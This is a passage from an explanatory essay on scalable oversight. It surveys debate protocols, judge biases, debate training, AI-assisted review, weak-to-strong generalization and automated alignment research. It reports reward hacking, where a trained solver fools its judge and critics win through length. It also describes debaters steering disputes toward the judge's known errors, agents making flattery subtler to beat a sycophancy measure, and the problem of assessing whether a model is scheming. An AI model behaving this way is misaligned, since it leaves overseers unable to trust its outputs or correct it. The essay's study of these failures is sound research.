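Theorists have tried to work out how good the judge must be. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for problems with sufficiently stable decompositions, which roughly means that people can split the problem into simpler claims without small errors on those claims overturning the conclusion. Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, asking questions and using only the answers, can do better on this class of problems. Anyone relying on the result first has to decide whether a real problem belongs to this class, and they may decide wrongly.

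*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, deals with judges who are consistently wrong about some questions. It assumes that

Pr(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ ε,

where x is a question drawn from some distribution μ, and nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong. In the proposed protocol, a debater called Alice argues that a claim is true and another called Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of the total. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive the judge being wrong about any such set.

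The guarantee depends on which questions μ includes. Suppose human judges incorrectly answer 1% of the questions they normally get. If trained debaters steer half of their disputes into that 1%, the judge will be wrong in about half of the debates. A company that tested its judges on ordinary questions would still report an error rate of 1%. To measure the error rate in debates, it can record the questions that trained debaters put to the judge, but it also needs to know the right answers.

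Somebody has to choose ε as well. If it is too small, the protocol doesn't cover all of the judge's errors, and if it is too large, Bob can throw out the few facts a true claim depends on, a problem one commenter raised. Someone in the discussion suggested increasing ε until the method stops making progress and then reducing it slightly, but acknowledged that this sets the value by what is competitive, not by what is safe.

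Experiments confirm that human judges have weaknesses a debater could use. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side targeted a known bias with extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to what they learn first. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

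The tactics moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Given how Liu and colleagues calculate this figure, it means a side was about 17 points more likely to win when it used a tactic than when its opponent did. None of the four tactics had a statistically significant effect on its own.

The figure probably overstates what a typical attempt at manipulation would achieve, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language models toward the manipulated side and none away from it. But training would also select tactics that work, and would do so using the actual judge. A fairer objection is that the longer arguments contained an additional supporting reason, and a judge who gives weight to another reason isn't necessarily biased.

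Carro and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence. They recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about a scientific topic, such as whether anyone had developed supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve under consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single AI argued for one answer.

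A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so more than half of the 16-point gain only brings judges up to chance. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final accuracy a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. The debates changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but over two-fifths of the judges ended with the wrong answer.

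The experiment also contains a possible specification error. No subject experts checked the statements that Carro and colleagues used as ground truth. One statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, but the ban covered only flights over land, and Concorde flew to New York for decades. A judge who knew this might reasonably have hesitated to choose the answer marked correct.

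Debate may do less for people who firmly hold a false belief. In Rahman, Issaka and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), judges of claims about COVID-19 did 10.0 points better with debate than with consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 for skeptics, whose errors most needed correcting. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics on which people had weaker beliefs, which could explain why their judges changed their minds more readily.

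Replacing the human judge with a model gives mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of identical models did worse when they had to reach a consensus, and mixing model families doesn't make errors independent, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found. Carro and colleagues report that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

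### Debate as a training method

Most of these studies hold debates without training the debaters to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train them, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a judge model supplies the reward. Working at Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. In the debate version, a copy of the model criticized the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was one minus the solver's.

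The solver learned to fool the judge when there was no critic, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Debate, which adds a critic, kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The longer period of accurate verdicts matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

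The result depended on a length limit that people added after early runs went wrong. In those runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 150 words. They expect debate training to produce critics that fool the judge unless developers add such restrictions. But too strict a limit can prevent the critic from explaining a real flaw.

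Choosing the limit is thus a new human task, and a mistake in it affects every debate in the training run. Kenton and colleagues could see the effects of their choices because they had the correct answers, which they used only for measurement. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that much of what developers want has no such answer key. For example, code should be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests. A company training on such work could include some problems with known answers throughout the run and check whether the truthful side keeps winning on them, but this would miss a weakness that appears only on the other problems.

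### AI assistance for human reviewers

A less drastic proposal keeps human reviewers and gives them an AI assistant, which might criticize an answer, look up the evidence or point to the step most likely to be wrong. The reviewers then stop searching for every fault themselves. The company might also divide the cases between the AI and people, so that people don't see some cases at all.

Supporters have good reason to expect a person and an AI system together to do better than either alone. Some faults are hard to find but easy to confirm, so an AI system can read a thousand pages and a person can check the one sentence it flags. People may also know things that the AI doesn't, especially about what they want. Recchia and colleagues cite an early sandwiching experiment in which people who could question a language model did better on difficult test questions than either the people or the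 model did alone.

Suppose the health chatbot gives 10,000 answers, 8,000 about drug facts and 2,000 to distressed users. The error rates below are assumptions.

| Who judges | Errors on drug facts | Errors on replies to distressed users | Total errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI overseer judges everything (4% and 20% wrong) | 320 | 400 | 720 |
| People judge everything (12% and 10% wrong) | 960 | 200 | 1,160 |
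| AI judges drug facts, people judge the rest | 320 | 200 | 520 |
| Same plan, with a bad sorting rule | 320 | 350 | 670 |

In the last row, an engineer sends every answer that mentions a drug to the AI. If 1,500 of the 2,000 distressed users mentioned one, people would see only the other 500. The 1,500 would include anyone who asks how many pills would be fatal. The mistake removes three-quarters of the benefit of dividing the work, but the total is still lower than for the AI alone, so the company could easily miss it.

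A company could also sort verdicts by the judge's confidence, accepting the most confident ones and sending the rest elsewhere. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who gave their confidence as at least 85 out of 100 after a debate were right 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% overall. But those verdicts made up only 27.6% of the total, and a quarter of them were wrong. Some judge models are equally confident when right and wrong, so the company would have to test this rule separately for an AI judge.

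Assistance can also fail to help. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two language models, average accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each model was told to argue for one of the answers. Models that gave their honest opinion might have been more useful, or might have led everyone to the same mistake.

Recchia and colleagues raise another problem with measuring success by verdicts alone. A reviewer may reject a flawed answer after the assistant points to something that isn't wrong with it. The verdict is right, but the assistant has not learned or demonstrated anything that will help with the next case. Testers should therefore record which flaw the reviewer identified.

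To find errors in the sorting rule, a company can have people and the AI judge a random sample of cases without seeing each other's verdicts. The sample has to include cases that the rule would not normally send to people.

### Training strong models on weak labels

People might also label the cases they can manage and hope that a stronger model learns the right idea from them, including for cases too hard for people. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. The small model labeled examples, and the researchers trained a larger one on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

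PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. With labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This required an addition to the training method that rewarded the student for confident answers even when they contradicted the labels.

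A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot about the task, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. The student may ignore many scattered mistakes in the labels because they are harder to learn than consistent ones. If the people who label answers about drugs always approve a certain dangerous combination, the student may learn to approve it too, and extend the error to combinations the labelers never saw. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make human errors particularly easy for them to imitate.

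People stop judging the hardest outputs, but they still choose which cases to label, how to label them, how far the student model may depart from the labels, and how to measure the results. Kenton and colleagues' debates recovered 45% of a performance gap, but the gap was under five percentage points. A company that reported only the share of the gap recovered (PGR) could give its managers the wrong impression of the improvement, even if it calculated the figure correctly.

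A related plan is to train a model on an easier task and rely on the ability carrying over to a harder one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design good ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, predicting their results accurately is of little use. Confirming that the ability has carried over requires judging the model's work on the harder task, which the plan was supposed to avoid. The best available check is a small set of hard cases on which experts have spent far more time than they could in ordinary labeling.

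### Automated alignment research

In the most ambitious proposal, AI agents would research how to make the next generation of AI systems safe, and each generation would help to assess the one after it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe the end product as an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal).

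They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming. Some of the work involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

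Individual studies can all be sound and still lead to a bad assessment. Suppose people initially put the chance that a system is scheming at 20%. Ten experiments all have reassuring results, which are certain if it isn't scheming and have a 50% chance each if it is. If the experiments are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. But suppose they all depend on one theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the results are reassuring whatever the truth. The chance of scheming is then

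(0.2 × p) ÷ (0.2 × p + 0.8), where p = 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1.

This comes to about 2.5%, a hundred times as high. A thousand more experiments based on the same theory would hardly reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues think existing debate methods can't yet deal with this, because the methods break a claim into parts but have no satisfactory way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are related.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. But a mistaken safety assessment might lead a company to release a dangerous system before anybody could correct the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues offer a reasoned argument without comparing error rates, and they grant that human research has the same weaknesses. The claim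 that errors in automated research would be harder to find is plausible but still needs testing.

Agents already do some of this research, but they work toward measures that people chose. Bowkis and colleagues give the performance gap recovered as an example. An agent can improve a score without fixing the problem it is meant to measure. If a measure of sycophancy counted only open flattery, an agent could score well by making the flattery subtler.

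Choosing what is worth researching is a different skill, and Bowkis and colleagues count it among the tasks that are hard to supervise. A company could test a model by having it pick the better of two research proposals in 100 pairs that experts had already judged. If the model matched the experts 60 times, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 69%, so the model might be little better than chance.

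Even a larger test would only compare the model with the experts' opinions, since nobody would know which proposals would have led to the best research. The model could be right when it disagrees with the experts, but a company would need evidence of that before handing such decisions to it.

As long as people choose the goals and measures, a human mistake in a measure affects every study that relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose their own measures eventually. A bad measure would then be a machine error that people had failed to catch. They suggest hiding errors in a body of research to see whether reviewers with AI assistance find them, and having agents work on finished research projects whose results the agents haven't seen.

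### Errors that human reviewers would also miss

Defenders of these proposals can reply that no careful person is available who could do this work directly. Human reviewers also follow bad guidelines, and experts overlook many flaws even in work they are qualified to judge. Several of the proposals are meant to catch specification errors that such reviewers would miss. A debater can show the judge a case where a criterion leads to an absurd result, and a model given the reason for a rule can report that the rule defeats its purpose. AI auditors have already found contradictions between instructions and grading code that experts had overlooked.

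Debate can expose errors in the standard for judging answers if people design the system to let debaters challenge that standard. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, the judge decided only whether the final answer was correct, so a critic could not win by arguing that the problem was badly stated. That was sensible for mathematics, but the same design would prevent a critic of medical advice from challenging the rubric. A company using debate for medical advice would have to allow challenges to the rubric as well as the answer, while guarding against debaters that attack a sound rubric because they are losing.

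AI systems can help with only some kinds of specification error. They can point out that two instructions conflict or that a rule has an unforeseen consequence, and a person can often then confirm it. If a company has clearly and consistently asked for the wrong thing, an AI system may suspect this, but people have to decide what they want. An auditor of that decision would also need a standard to judge it by, which is the same regress that already affects ordinary overseers.

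| Proposal | What people stop judging | What people must specify or build | How a mistake spreads | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution or model specification | Whether each answer is harmful or appropriate | Principles, reasons, priorities and examples | To every situation in which the model relies on the faulty passage | People and the model decide the same hard cases separately |
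| Debate | The whole piece of work | The question, the rules, the length limits, the choice of judge and the assumed error rate | Debaters learn to steer disputes toward what the judge gets wrong | Debates on questions with known answers, repeated throughout training |
| AI assistance for reviewers | The search for faults, or the cases sent to the AI | The rule for dividing the work, and what the assistant shows | To every case that the rule sends to the wrong judge | People and the AI separately judge a random sample of all cases |
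| Strong models trained on weak labels | The strong model's hardest outputs | Labels for easier cases, the training method and the measure of success | The model extends a consistent labeling error to cases nobody labeled | A small set of hard cases that experts label with much more time |
| Automated alignment research | Individual experiments, and later whole safety assessments | The failures to work on, the measures and the way of combining evidence | To every study that uses a bad measure, and then to the decision to release a system | Errors hidden in a body of research, and finished projects whose results the agents haven't seen |
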